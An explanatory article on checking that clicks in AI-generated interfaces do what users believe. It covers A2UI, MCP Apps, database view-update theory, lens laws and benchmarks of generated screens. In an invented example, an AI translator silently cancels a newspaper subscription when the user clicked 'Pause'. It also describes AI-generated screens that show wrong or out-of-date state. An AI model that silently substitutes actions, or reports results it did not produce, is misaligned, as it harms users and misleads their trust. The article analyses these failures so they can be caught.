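# Checking That Actions in an AI-Generated Interface Do What the User Believes

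## How a click on a generated screen becomes a real action

A generated interface is a screen with working controls that an AI model creates on request. The user types the request into a chat window, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) creates whatever buttons, sliders and tables seem to suit it. The screen may last a few minutes, and perhaps only one person sees it. Developers of ordinary software, by contrast, design, build and test their screens before anyone uses them.

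Some generated screens, such as a calculator, don't affect anything outside themselves. Others show and change things that exist independently of the screen, such as a bank account, a calendar, a folder of files or a thermostat. These accounts, files, databases and devices are the underlying system. When a generated screen is connected to an underlying system, a click can move money or delete a document, and the user has little except the button's wording to tell them what will happen. It is hard to know whether the resulting action is the one the user believed they were taking.

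OpenAI brought generated interfaces to a mass audience on 7 October 2026, when it launched Intelligent UI in ChatGPT together with GPT-6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe answers that combine text, visuals and interactive elements, such as calculators, bill splitters and games. OpenAI's help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, says users need no special prompt to get one. The rollout began with paid plans and was due to reach free ones a day later. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, tried the feature on four everyday uses, described it as free for everyone, and judged it not ready for prime time. It is unclear how many free users have it now, because the help page ties Intelligent UI to GPT-6 and lists the free plan under an older model.

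OpenAI does not state in its launch note or help page whether a control drawn by Intelligent UI can change anything in an outside account. The tools it gives as examples all run inside the conversation. ChatGPT can reach outside accounts in other ways, which OpenAI lists separately. Since 27 October 2026, users have been able to connect iCloud and have ChatGPT update calendar events. Since 29 September, plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services, have been able to include their own panels and forms. The link between a generated screen and a real action is easier to study in two published designs, A2UI and MCP Apps, whose documentation describes the messages that pass between screen and system.

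### One click, from start to finish

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for help with monthly spending, and the assistant draws a panel of four subscriptions: video at £15, music at £12, cloud storage at £10 and a newspaper at £9, for a total of £46 a month. Each has a "Pause" button beside it. The first three providers let customers pause, but the newspaper only lets them cancel and charges £14 to rejoin. The user is going away for a month, wants the paper again afterwards, and clicks "Pause" next to it.

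Between the request and the result, eight things happen.

1. Software reads the state of the underlying system. Here it fetches names and prices from the four providers. It does not fetch everything, and the newspaper's rejoining fee stays where it was, in the terms and conditions.
2. The model generates the screen. It selects what to display and writes the words on the buttons. The part of the underlying system's state that the screen displays is the view. In this case the view contains four names, four prices and a total.
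3. The user forms a belief. Four identical buttons labelled "Pause" suggest that payments will stop and that the subscription can resume later on the same terms.
4. The user clicks.
5. The interface sends an event, which is a message about what the user did, usually a name plus some values. This one might have the name `pause_subscription` and the value "newspaper".
6. A translator turns the event into operations on the underlying system. The translator is whatever does this job: a language model, fixed code, or some of each. Its output is often a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The newspaper has no pause operation, so suppose the translator settles for `cancel_subscription`.
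7. The operation runs, and the newspaper closes the subscription.
8. The screen reports back. The panel marks the newspaper "Paused" and the total drops to £37.

The new total is correct and would not make the user suspicious, since a pause and a cancellation both take £9 off the monthly bill and the £14 does not appear until a month later.

Software can log nearly everything in this sequence, from the data it fetched to the newspaper's reply. It can't log what the user believed the click would do, though that belief is what one would want to compare with the final operation.

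A generated interface normally sits inside a larger application, such as a chat client, which displays it and passes on its requests. This application is called the host. Some providers have only a website, with no operations that a tool call could reach. For these, the translator may hand the job to a computer-use agent, a model that operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. One click on the subscriptions panel would then set off a series of clicks on the newspaper's website, which the user may never see.

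### A2UI: the model picks from a catalog

A2UI is Google's protocol for generated interfaces, and Android gained support for it in September 2026. Its central idea is that the model describes a screen but doesn't write code for it. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) defines a catalog of approved components, such as Text, Button and Row. The agent, meaning the model and the software around it, sends a list of components in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A program on the user's side, called the renderer, draws them. A company can substitute its own catalog, which limits the model to components already in the company's app.

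The agent sends the screen's content separately from its structure. One kind of message lists the components, and another fills a data model, a small store of values from which the components take their text and numbers. The agent can update either without resending the other.

A2UI's *Handling User Actions*, a guide for developers, explains what a button contains. In the notation that the guide uses, version 0.9, the newspaper's button and its label could look like this:

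```json
[
  {
    "id": "pause-news-label",
    "component": "Text",
    "text": "Pause"
  },
  {
    "id": "pause-news",
    "component": "Button",
    "child": "pause-news-label",
    "action": {
      "event": {
        "name": "pause_subscription",
        "context": {
          "provider": {"path": "/subscriptions/3/provider"},
          "price": {"path": "/subscriptions/3/price"}
        }
      }
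    }
  }
]
```

The `path` entries point into the data model, where the newspaper is item 3 because the count starts at zero. (Version 1.0 writes `@path` instead.) When the user clicks, the renderer looks up the two values and sends an event:

```json
{
  "version": "v0.9",
  "action": {
    "name": "pause_subscription",
    "surfaceId": "subscriptions-panel",
    "sourceComponentId": "pause-news",
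    "timestamp": "2026-12-05T09:15:00Z",
    "context": {"provider": "newspaper", "price": 9}
  }
}
```

The model writes the button's label and the event's name as two separate strings. A validator can confirm that the button's `child` refers to an existing component, but it does not compare that component's text with the event's name, which is only an identifier that the agent's code recognizes. With the event, the agent receives the button's identifier but not its label. It could look up what the user saw only if it kept a copy of the screen from the time of the click, because a later update can change the label without changing the action.

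A2UI is stricter about the values. The renderer writes each keystroke and ticked box into its local data model immediately, before it assembles an event. According to A2UI, this means there are no race conditions between typing and clicking. If a user changes a party of four to five and immediately presses "Book", the event will contain five. However, the renderer reads the value from whichever path the model chose, even if that path is wrong. If the model had wired the newspaper's button to item 2, the renderer would send "cloud storage".

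According to A2UI's documentation, the agent then "usually converts the event into a hidden user query for the LLM", and this step matters most for the user's belief. In the guide's restaurant booking example, a few lines of code recognize the event's name, extract the time and party size, put them into an English sentence about a user who submitted a reservation, and pass that sentence to the language model as if the user had typed it. For the subscriptions panel, the sentence might be "User asked to pause the newspaper subscription, £9 a month."

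In this usual arrangement, then, a language model translates the click into an action. Clicking an A2UI button may send the model a request in prose, which it acts on as it would any other request, whereas people have decades of experience with buttons that do the same thing every time. If the model finds no pause operation for the newspaper, it might tell the user so, or it might treat cancelling as the nearest available option. The event is consistent with both responses, and the user wrote neither the event nor the request.

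A2UI allows other routes too, and a user could not tell them apart by looking.

- A button can run a function on the user's own device, for example to open a web page. In that case, A2UI notes, the agent does not learn that the click happened.
- A user can skip the button altogether. If the agent has asked the renderer to attach the whole data model to each message, the user can type or say "okay, submit", and the model combines those words with the current values on the form.
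- Version 1.0 adds typed function calls between the screen and the agent, which software checks against the definitions in the catalog. A call of this kind can deliver a provider and a price as separate fields, with no English sentence in between. That removes one act of interpretation. The check still concerns the form of the call, and a function with "pause" in its name can contain code that cancels.

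When several agents share a conversation, the click event also has to reach the right one. A central program, the orchestrator, records which agent created each screen and sends clicks on that screen to that agent. If the four subscriptions came from four agents, the agent that owned a combined panel would have to contact the other three.

The protocol's main promise is security. Because the agent sends only descriptions, not program code, it cannot insert a malicious script into the screen, and it can trigger only behaviors that developers registered in advance. In Version 1.0, the renderer must also refuse to run certain functions, such as the one that opens a link, unless a real user gesture triggered them. A2UI also lets the renderer disable a button while a required field is empty, with a warning to developers that this does not replace checks on the agent's side. These rules are worth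 having, but the newspaper case would satisfy all of them, because the components came from the catalog, a person clicked, and the values were correct.

### MCP Apps: a web page in a sandbox

The second design starts from web pages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that gives language models access to outside data and tools. A company runs an MCP server that offers operations such as `list_subscriptions`, and a host connects to it. *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) extended the standard so that a server can supply a screen along with its tools. Shopify, Hugging Face and ElevenLabs were among those already using a forerunner called MCP-UI.

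An MCP Apps screen is an HTML web page and, unlike an A2UI description, can contain working code. The host therefore displays it in a sandboxed iframe, an embedded page with restricted permissions. The screen communicates with the host through JSON-RPC, a message format for calling named procedures in another program.

In the subscriptions case, the server would declare a template for the panel in advance and attach it to `list_subscriptions`. When the model calls that tool, the host loads the template, and the tool's result supplies the names and prices. When the user clicks "Pause", code in the page turns the click into a request for a particular tool with particular arguments. The host forwards the request to the server, which carries it out. No language model has to read anything between the click and the operation, and the same click produces the same request unless someone changes the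 code in the page or on the server.

For apps inside ChatGPT, OpenAI gives developers one function, `callTool`, that lets the screen call a tool directly, and another, `sendFollowUpMessage`, that posts a message for the model to handle, much like A2UI's hidden query. A developer could use either function for the same "Pause" button.

MCP Apps has four protections, which Salomon and colleagues derive from an analysis of possible threats. The screen must run in a sandbox, and all its messages to the host pass through a channel that the host can log. Each host decides whether to review a template before displaying it, and whether to require the user's approval before a tool call from the screen runs.

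Of the protections, reviewing templates in advance comes closest to checking whether a button's label matches what the button does. A reviewer with the template can read the label, find the code behind it, and see which tool that code calls. Salomon and colleagues required servers to declare templates beforehand partly to allow this review. They considered letting a server return the screen together with a tool's result, as MCP-UI did, which is more convenient for developers. They deferred that option because it made both review and fast loading harder.

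A template declared in advance is not, strictly, a generated interface. The design is still relevant to generated interfaces, since a model can also write HTML, and a page written that way would need the same sandbox, channel and host. But early review would lose much of its benefit, because the page does not exist before the user's request. A host could review each new page in the seconds before it appears, or approve one general template and let the model fill in the rest. A general template keeps presentation apart from data, however, so if the word "Pause" arrives as data, a reviewer who approved the template has never seen it.

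Even a full review of the page can show only the name of the tool it calls, not what the tool does, because the server's code is outside the template. The page may correctly call `pause_subscription`, but the server cancels the subscription because this newspaper doesn't offer pauses.

The log records the requests that the screen sent, but a request need not include the label that prompted it. A host can capture an image of an HTML screen, which is one reason Salomon and colleagues give for starting with that format, but capturing images is not one of the four protections. In the newspaper example, the log might contain a well-formed call from a properly sandboxed page, with the user's approval attached if the host asked for it. To discover that anything went wrong, an investigator would have to compare that entry with a picture of the panel and know that the newspaper cancelled the subscription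 and charges £14 to restore it.

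## What it means for the translation to be faithful

An investigator comparing the logged operation with the panel needs a rule for deciding when the two match. Database researchers worked one out around 1980 for people who edit an on-screen table extracted from a larger database. The rule uses four symbols, which the subscriptions panel can illustrate.

- `s` is the state of the underlying system before the click, meaning everything the four providers hold about the user's accounts.
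- `get` computes the view from that state, so `get(s)` is the panel with four active rows and a total of £46.
- `u` is the change the user makes in the view. Clicking the newspaper's button marks its row as paused and takes £9 off the total.
- `t(u)` is the operation that the translator runs in response, so `t(u)(s)` is the state of the accounts afterwards.

At the very least, a faithful translation has to satisfy this equation:

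```
get(t(u)(s)) = u(get(s))
```

The left side of the equation is the panel that software produces by rereading the real accounts after the operation has run on them. The right side is the old panel with the user's change made to it. Suppose the user pauses music, which costs £12 and which the provider can pause. Both sides then show music paused and a total of £34. If the translator had paused cloud storage by mistake, the left side would show cloud storage paused and a total of £36, and the equation would fail.

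*Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) requires the equation to hold for every state the system could be in, not just the current one. For example, an operation that pauses "the last subscription on the list" may correctly pause the newspaper now, but it will pause the wrong subscription once the user adds another one below the newspaper.

The left side also has to come from the underlying system. If a panel greys out its own row after a click without reading the accounts again, it has only computed the right side twice.

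### The view-update problem

Generated interfaces have the same problem that databases have with updating views. A view is a saved query whose result looks like an ordinary table. Payroll staff, for example, might have a view of names and salaries that leaves out home addresses. Changing something in a view is harder than reading it because the data is stored in other tables, and software has to find a change to those tables that produces the change the user wanted. *Incremental Relational Lenses* (2018) notes that some changes to a view match several possible changes to the source tables, while others may match none. This is known as the view-update problem.

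An invented example shows both difficulties. A company stores file permissions in two tables:

| Member | Group |
|---|---|
| Ana | Design |
| Ben | Finance |
| Cleo | Finance |

| Group | Shared file |
|---|---|
| Design | logo |
| Finance | budget |
| Finance | payroll |

An assistant combines them into a panel showing who can open what. The panel has five lines (Ana–logo, Ben–budget, Ben–payroll, Cleo–budget and Cleo–payroll), each with a "Remove" button.

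Suppose the user clicks "Remove" beside Ana–logo. The translator can take Ana out of the Design group, stop sharing the logo with Design, or do both. All three options leave the same four lines on the panel, so the equation holds for each. But they differ in what people can see later. Ana won't see the next file shared with Design if she has been taken out of the group, and the next person to join Design won't see the logo if it is no longer shared with the group.

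Then the user clicks "Remove" beside Ben–budget. Taking Ben out of Finance also ends his access to payroll, and unsharing the budget with Finance also ends Cleo's access to it. Either way, a line the user didn't touch disappears from the panel, so the equation fails. A translator that can only delete rows can't translate this click faithfully. One that can also add rows could move Ben to a new group that shares only payroll, which satisfies the equation but may confuse whoever administers the groups.

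*Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) contains a similar case. A view of authors and topics includes the pair (John, XML) because John publishes in two journals that both cover XML. Removing the pair takes two deletions, one per journal, and there are four ways to choose them. All four also change the rest of the view, and one deletes John's link to another topic, CUBE. In *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002) treat the choice as an optimization problem of minimizing these side effects. They found this computationally intractable for some common types of view.

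Even the smallest change may be wrong, because the right choice depends on what the data means. In *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time*, Keller (1986) describes two views with similar structures, one for a manager in New York and one for the manager of a baseball team. Deleting a person from the New York view should delete that person's record, but deleting a player from the team view should only change a field so that the record no longer matches the view. A program can't distinguish these cases by the structure of the tables.

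In Keller's solution, when the database administrator defines a view, software asks a series of questions about what deletions, insertions and replacements should do. The answers determine the translator, and users can then edit the view without further questions. Keller saw that this is worthwhile only for views that people use repeatedly. For a view that someone creates on the spot through a natural-language dialog, answering the questions would take more effort than it saves, so he suggested relying on heuristics and user profiles. Generated interfaces are views of this kind, and the user may click only once before the panel disappears.

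### Conditions on hidden state

The equation compares one view with another, so it does not limit changes to hidden state, the part of the underlying system that the view leaves out. Researchers have disagreed about whether to add such a limit.

Dayal and Bernstein (1978), in *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, set out to define correct translation formally. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, place Dayal and Bernstein's fuller 1982 theory on the permissive side, matching its notion of "exactly performing an update" to the equation above. If no reasonable translation exists, the update fails. Wang, Rundensteiner and Mani (2005), in *Updating XML Views Published over Relational Databases*, state the permissive criterion in words, requiring that the translation make exactly the requested change and affect nothing else in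 the view. Even this kind of correctness is hard to achieve. Under Dayal and Bernstein's 1978 theorems, a view update is possible in very few situations, "even fewer, in fact, than intuition might suggest".

Bancilhon and Spyratos are stricter. They require that if a request changes nothing in the view, it changes nothing in the database:

```
if u(get(s)) = get(s), then t(u)(s) = s
```

In their example, a view lists departments and their managers. A user asks to replace manager 2 with W in one department, but the current data contains no match, so the view stays the same. A translator that also added an employee to every department would still satisfy the faithfulness equation, because the view doesn't list employees. The added condition rules out this translator.

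A translator could still pass both tests if it hired the extra people only when a manager really changed. Cancelling the newspaper is such a case because the hidden change happens along with a visible one. Bancilhon and Spyratos therefore want the hidden state to stay constant. *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022) explains the intuition that a user's edit to a view should change only the information in that view, and that any other change is an unintended side effect.

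To make this exact, they define a complement, a second view that the user doesn't see. Together, the view and its complement contain enough information to reconstruct the whole database. If `hid` computes the complement, the translation also has to satisfy:

```
hid(t(u)(s)) = hid(s)
```

At most one translation can satisfy both equations, because the two views together determine the entire state. In the file-sharing example, holding group membership constant leaves only one of the three options for Ana, unsharing the logo.

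A view usually has several possible complements, however, and they lead to different results. Bancilhon and Spyratos give the example of a database of products with their cost, sale price, profit and profit rate (profit divided by cost). The user sees only products and costs, and cuts every cost by 10 percent. With illustrative numbers, take a product that costs £100 and sells for £150, a profit of £50. Its cost falls to £90, and the rest depends on what the translator holds constant:

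| Held constant | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | £150 | £60 | 67% |
| Profit | £140 | £50 | 56% |
| Profit rate | £135 | £45 | 50% |

The user sees £90 in all three cases. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that a view has no unique smallest complement unless it shows everything or nothing. The instruction "leave the hidden state alone" is therefore incomplete, and someone has to decide beforehand which part to leave alone.

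They also prove that translators must hold something constant under two assumptions: users can cancel the effect of any change they make, and two changes in a row have the same result as one combined change. Suppose a user replaces a manager and then puts the old one back. The view is the same as at the start, so the combined change amounts to no change. The database must therefore also return to its original state, with any extra employees gone.

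Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected to the assumption about cancelling, pointing out that other reasonable translators exist without it. He seems to be right, at least for many everyday buttons. A "Send" button can work correctly even though nobody can reliably unsend an email.

### The lens laws

Foster and colleagues approached the problem through programming languages, defining a lens as a pair of functions, `get` and `put`. As before, `get` extracts a view from a state. `put` takes an edited view and the old state and returns a new state. In their address-book example, the state contains names, phone numbers and web addresses, and the view omits the web addresses. When someone edits Pat's number in the view, `put` writes the new number into the address book and keeps Pat's web address from the old state.

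Three laws describe how the two functions should fit together, where `a` and `b` are edited views:

| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| GetPut | `put(get(s), s) = s` | Saving a view that nobody has edited changes nothing. |
| PutGet | `get(put(a, s)) = a` | After someone saves an edited view, reading the system gives that same view. |
| PutPut | `put(b, put(a, s)) = put(b, s)` | Saving one edited view and then another has the same result as saving only the later one. |

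PutGet is the faithfulness equation in another form. Suppose the translator applies the user's change to the current view and saves the result, so that `t(u)(s) = put(u(get(s)), s)`. Then, by PutGet, reading the system afterwards gives `u(get(s))`. GetPut requires that a request with no visible effect have no hidden effect either. *Applicative bidirectional programming* calls PutGet consistency and GetPut acceptability. Apart from some technicalities, the lenses that satisfy all three laws are the same as Bancilhon and Spyratos's constant-complement translators.

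A lens that resets a hidden counter to zero at every save breaks GetPut. A lens breaks PutGet if its view contains a number that `put` doesn't save, much like a settings page with a slider that does nothing.

PutPut is more contentious. Foster and colleagues describe a text with a hidden version number that goes up by one whenever the text changes. If someone edits the text and then restores the original wording, the version number ends up two higher. This lens satisfies GetPut and PutGet but breaks PutPut, though there is nothing wrong with it as software. Foster and colleagues leave PutPut optional because several of their own building blocks can't satisfy it.

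They also summarize work by Hegner, who thinks the appropriate standard depends on the user. The looser standard is useful for people who know that the view is a convenient way to edit a larger database. The stricter one is better for people who shouldn't need to know about the database, though it allows them fewer changes. Someone who clicks "Pause" on a panel that didn't exist a minute ago probably needs the stricter standard.

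### The newspaper subscription, worked through

Suppose the panel greys out any subscription with no payment due. The table compares a real pause, if the newspaper offered one, with the cancellation that took place.

| | Before | After a real pause | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's row (visible) | Active, £9 | Grey, "Paused" | Grey, "Paused" |
| Monthly total (visible) | £46 | £37 | £37 |
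| Subscription (hidden) | Open | Open | Closed |
| Fee to return to £9 a month (hidden) | £0 | £0 | £14 |

The user's change greys out the row and reduces the total to £37. Cancelling the subscription and reading the accounts again gives the same panel, so the equation holds. GetPut also holds, since the accounts don't change unless someone changes the panel. But the user has lost the chance to return at £9 with no fee, which the panel never displayed.

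A condition on hidden state detects the loss. If the complement includes the fee to return, the condition requires that fee to stay at £0, but cancellation raises it to £14. Cancellation also violates PutPut. If the user later clicks "Resume" and the translator rejoins, the panel again shows four active rows and a total of £46, but the user is £14 poorer than if they had never clicked.

A real pause would probably violate PutPut too, because the newspaper would record the date of the pause and keep that record after the user resumed. A leftover date and a £14 charge both satisfy the faithfulness equation, and both violate PutPut in the same way. But the user would accept the date and object to the charge.

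One remedy is to add a "Fee to resume" column to the panel, with £0 in the newspaper's row. The change the user expects leaves that figure at £0, but cancellation changes it to £14, so the equation now fails, as it should. The equation covers any fact that is moved from the hidden state into the view in this way. But the panel's designer has to know that the fee is worth including.

### Three relations that can fail

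In the database theory, users state `u` exactly, for example by asking to delete a particular row, but on a generated panel they click a word such as "Pause". The model that wrote that label didn't define what pausing does to the account, so anyone checking the translation has to infer `u` from the label and its surroundings. This makes it useful to separate three relations.

| Relation | It holds when | It fails when, for example |
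|---|---|---|
| Screen to system | The panel displays the current accounts correctly | The newspaper now costs £11 and the panel still displays £9 |
| Action to screen | The operation does what the control indicates | The newspaper's button pauses cloud storage |
| Belief to screen | The user expects what the control indicates | The user thinks "Pause" lasts one month, and it lasts until they click "Resume" |

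The faithfulness equation tests whether the action matches the screen. It assumes that `get` reads the accounts correctly and that `u` is what the user intended. Any of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

In the newspaper case, it is hard to say which relation failed because the answer depends on what "Pause" means. If it means only that payments stop, the operation matched the button and the user expected too much. If it also means that the subscription can resume on the same terms, the user read the button correctly and the operation was wrong. Even a complete log of the click is consistent with both meanings, so it can't be used to decide between them.

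Deciding between them requires a list of the consequences the user cares about. That list has to come from the user, from someone who knows how newspaper subscriptions work, or from general defaults such as money owed, loss of data, effects on other people and whether the user can go back. It can't come from the underlying system. The newspaper's database may contain the £14 fee, the date of the last login and the format of the delivery address, but it doesn't mark the fee as the one that matters to this user. The list can't come from the screen either, because the fee isn't shown there.

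With such a list, the definition has two parts. The faithfulness equation holds, and for every consequence `c` on the list:

```
c(t(u)(s)) = the value that the screen led the user to expect
```

For the newspaper, `c` is the fee to resume and the expected value is £0. Often the expected value is the old value, and such entries amount to a hand-picked part of the complement. In other entries, the value should change. For example, someone who clicks "Pay rent" expects the landlord's balance to rise, even if the panel doesn't display it.

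Nobody can write a complete list of consequences, because people often discover that they cared about something only when they lose it. A translation can therefore be faithful only with respect to the consequences that someone thought to include. An incomplete list is still better than none. The cancellation would pass if the equation were the only test, and holding all hidden state constant would rule out even a real pause, because a pause records a date. Wang and colleagues call this second requirement, the constant-complement criterion, too restrictive to be practical. In the newspaper example, a short list that included what it takes to go back would have been enough.

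### Hard cases

The newspaper has no pause operation, so no translation of that click meets the full definition. The translator can refuse, which Keller counts as a legitimate translation as long as the user or program that made the request finds out. A silent refusal would violate the equation, because the accounts would stay the same while the user expects a grey row and a total of £37.

Finding the problem before drawing the button would be better still. Wang and colleagues examine the definition of a view and the structure of the database in advance, and sort possible updates into those that software can always translate, those it can translate under certain conditions and those it can never translate. A similar check on the subscriptions panel would give the newspaper a different button, perhaps "Cancel (£14 to rejoin)".

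In a shared system, someone else can change the accounts after the panel is drawn but before the user clicks. Suppose the user's partner cancels cloud storage in that time, reducing the real total to £36. The user still sees £46 and clicks "Pause" beside the newspaper. A translator that treats the click as a change to one subscription will stop the newspaper's payments and bring the total to £27. The equation holds for the current state, even though the user expected £37.

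A translator that works like a lens could do something much worse and subscribe to cloud storage again, because it makes the accounts match the whole edited panel, in which cloud storage is still active. The total then comes to £37, as the user expected, and PutGet holds. Foster and colleagues designed their lenses for a synchronization program, which reconciles the different copies before it calls `put`. On a shared system, then, `u` should be the user's change and not the whole edited panel. The translator should also check that the facts the user relied on are still true when the operation runs. Those facts include the newspaper's price and terms, but probably not the state of cloud storage.

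When a language model does the translating, the same click might lead to a cancellation on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Keller excludes such translators. He lets an administrator choose a translator for any reason, but its output must then depend only on the database state and the requested update. A looser rule would let the model's output vary as long as every possible result meets the definition. The model could then remove Ana from the Design group one day and unshare the logo the next, if the user doesn't care about future files or future colleagues.

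Few developers could guarantee that a general-purpose model will produce a faithful result every time. They might settle for a minimum probability of one, which they can estimate from repeated trials. That probability describes the translator in general, so even at 99 percent, a user whose newspaper subscription falls in the remaining 1 percent has still lost £14.

Some users will hold beliefs that no translator could satisfy. For example, a user might think that pausing music brings a refund for the past six months, although nothing on the panel suggests it. The definition above doesn't count this as a translation error, because the expected values include only what the screen led the user to expect, not everything the user believes. The operation is still faithful, and the mismatch is between the user's belief and the screen.

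There is no sharp boundary between a mistaken user and a misleading screen, and someone still has to decide where to draw it when using a formal model of what users believe. If one person expects a refund, they probably misread the panel. But if half of users expect a paused newspaper subscription to resume at £9 with no fee, the word "Pause" gave them good reason to, whatever instructions the AI had when it wrote the label.

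## Errors in what the generated screen shows

The faithfulness equation doesn't help when the screen differs from the system, for example when the panel still shows £9 for a newspaper that now costs £11. A user who thinks the newspaper is worth £9 and leaves it alone has read the panel correctly and made a sensible decision. Checking the translator won't help either, because the user didn't click anything for it to translate.

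A generated screen can also misrepresent the task, for example by answering a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Many of these errors are silent failures, where the interface looks and behaves as if it were right.

### Two older accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. To close the valve, the control system had cut power to its electromagnet, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the electromagnet had power, not the valve's position. Cooling water kept escaping for more than two hours until someone closed a backup valve, and part of the reactor's core melted.

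The screen of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, showed operators what they had typed. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed `x` for X-ray, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and went back to change the entry to `e`. The screen displayed the correction, but the software had already started setting the magnets for an X-ray beam. This took about eight seconds, and the software missed edits made in that time. The machine fired a beam at X-ray strength without the equipment that normally weakens it. The patient later died, and the same fault gave a second patient there a fatal overdose the following month.

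A generated panel can repeat both mistakes. If the subscriptions panel marks a row "Paused" as soon as it sends the request, it repeats the mistake of the valve light. A form that displays a new value because the user typed it repeats the mistake of the Therac-25 screen. A2UI ensures that the event matches the form, but not that either matches the account. Software can detect a mismatch only by rereading the account after the action.

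### Screens that answer a different question

Engineers can correct a faulty indicator once for all later users, but a model that creates a new screen for each request can make a new error each time. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such errors occur with what-if questions, where a user adjusts some inputs to see how a predicted outcome changes.

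They assembled 405 questions about five public datasets, on subjects such as bank customers and advertising budgets. For each question, two people recorded what the user wanted under six headings: the part of the data to use, the outcome to predict, the inputs to change, the limits to respect, the goal (a maximum, a minimum or a target) and the type of analysis. The two disagreed at first on 179 questions but settled nearly all of these by discussion.

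The researchers then gave 150 of the questions to each of three models. Each model received a question and a description of the dataset, and wrote the code for the analysis and the interface in one pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no working interface in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5 in 20.7% and GPT-4o in 44.7%. Users can at least see these failures. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 81.9% of the working interfaces differed from the recorded intent in at least one respect. An automated judge did the scoring, and in a check on 40 interfaces it agreed with people 90% of the time, though less often about goals than about the other headings.

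One question was about weeks when a sales division had fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions, a measure of advertising. How much would two other kinds of advertising have to increase for sales to pass $950,000? GPT-5 produced what looked like a complete tool, with sliders, summary cards and a heat map of predicted sales. The highest prediction on the map was $933,027, and every card showed the target as out of reach. But when Gathani and colleagues ran the same analysis in their own system, it found increases that raised predicted sales to $1,253,612.

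GPT-5's code contained two errors. It used the 15,000 limit only to calculate the starting values, and trained its prediction model on all of the division's weeks. It also searched a grid of increases so poorly suited to the data that predicted sales hardly changed across it. Every slider worked, and neither error was visible on the screen. A manager who trusted the screen would have given up on the target.

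Goals and limits were among the headings that models got wrong most often. At worst, a model got the goal wrong in 77.5% of the interfaces where the question specified one, and the limits wrong in 58.2%. Gathani and colleagues attribute this to the fact that code can run without either. A program needs an outcome to predict, but if the model omits a spending limit, the sliders still move and the charts still update. When a question asked how to maximize the chance that customers would respond to a campaign, two of the three models optimized total spending instead.

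### Writing the intent down first

As a remedy, Gathani and colleagues have the model first fill in a short specification of the intent, with named fields for the goal, the limits, the part of the data to use and so on. A conventional program, the compiler, then builds the interface from the specification, and the same specification always produces the same interface. If the specification restricts the analysis to certain weeks, the compiler removes the other weeks before it trains the prediction model. GPT-5's first error with the sales tool could then occur only if that part of the specification were wrong.

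The model can set a field in the interface's specification incorrectly, and the resulting screen looks just as convincing as a correct one. In one case, the user wanted to know which variables best predicted an outcome, and the model set a field called `top` to -5 instead of 5. The interface listed the worst predictors in the same layout it would have used for the best ones. However, someone checking the specification only has to read a handful of fields instead of a whole program.

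GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a specification for each of the 405 questions, and 52.42% of the 1,215 specifications were correct at the first attempt. Of the 578 wrong ones, 58 failed to compile, and the other 520 would have produced plausible but incorrect interfaces. The researchers then told the model which type of error each wrong specification contained and showed it examples of how to correct that type. This raised the share of correct specifications to 80.42%.

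Gathani and colleagues point out that these percentages shouldn't be compared with the results for direct generation. The set of questions was larger, one of the models was different, and people had corrected the type of analysis before the models wrote their specifications. The 80.42% also depends on people having found each error and named its type. When models had to judge whether a specification contained any error, they were right only 64% of the time. Some repairs also introduced errors by changing correct fields.

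This makes the remedy hard to apply to a screen that appears seconds after the request, when no specialist is available to classify its errors. The user could classify them in principle, but Gathani and colleagues haven't yet tested whether ordinary users can read and correct a specification. A specification also guards only against misreading the request. The specification for the subscriptions panel might correctly require the current price of every subscription, but the panel would still show £9 if the software fetched an old price.

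### Tests with newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to all of these models. Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test newer models, and both include screens that depend on external data.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, a set of tasks such as changing a flight or a hotel booking. The model being tested looks up records in a database and generates a screen. A second model plays the user and operates the screen, and the tested model then carries out the request. A run succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded in 31.56% of runs.

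The screens were not the main reason for this low score. Claude Opus 5 succeeded slightly less often when it did the same tasks through a text conversation, in 28.0% to 28.7% of runs depending on the software around it. Better screens did help, though, as its success rate rose to 40.33% when a small model trained to write these interfaces took over only the screen-writing, working from the same records.

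In an analysis of four models, 52.0% of failures came from unsuccessful attempts to use the screen. Some screens let the user choose only one item from a list when the task required several. On a flight booking screen, the user couldn't change the cabin class, and the form submitted the wrong class even though the user's goal was fully specified. Most of the other failures involved wrong values in the final operation.

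*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user keeps asking for changes. Each task had five turns, an initial request and four revisions. On tasks where the screen had to work with a simulated outside system, GPT-5.5 passed 62.8% of turns and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2%, but each model passed all five turns in only 20% of these tasks. These tasks also had the longest lists of requirements, about 12 per turn, which probably explains part of the difficulty.

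One of the failures closely resembles the Therac-25 screen. Claude Opus 4.7 built a simulator for a drone in gusty wind, with a setting for how strongly the drone corrects its position. The testing software changed the setting from 2.20 to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The screen displayed each new value, but every run gave the same results, including an overshoot of 100% and a settling time of 10 seconds. A user could reasonably have concluded that the setting makes no difference.

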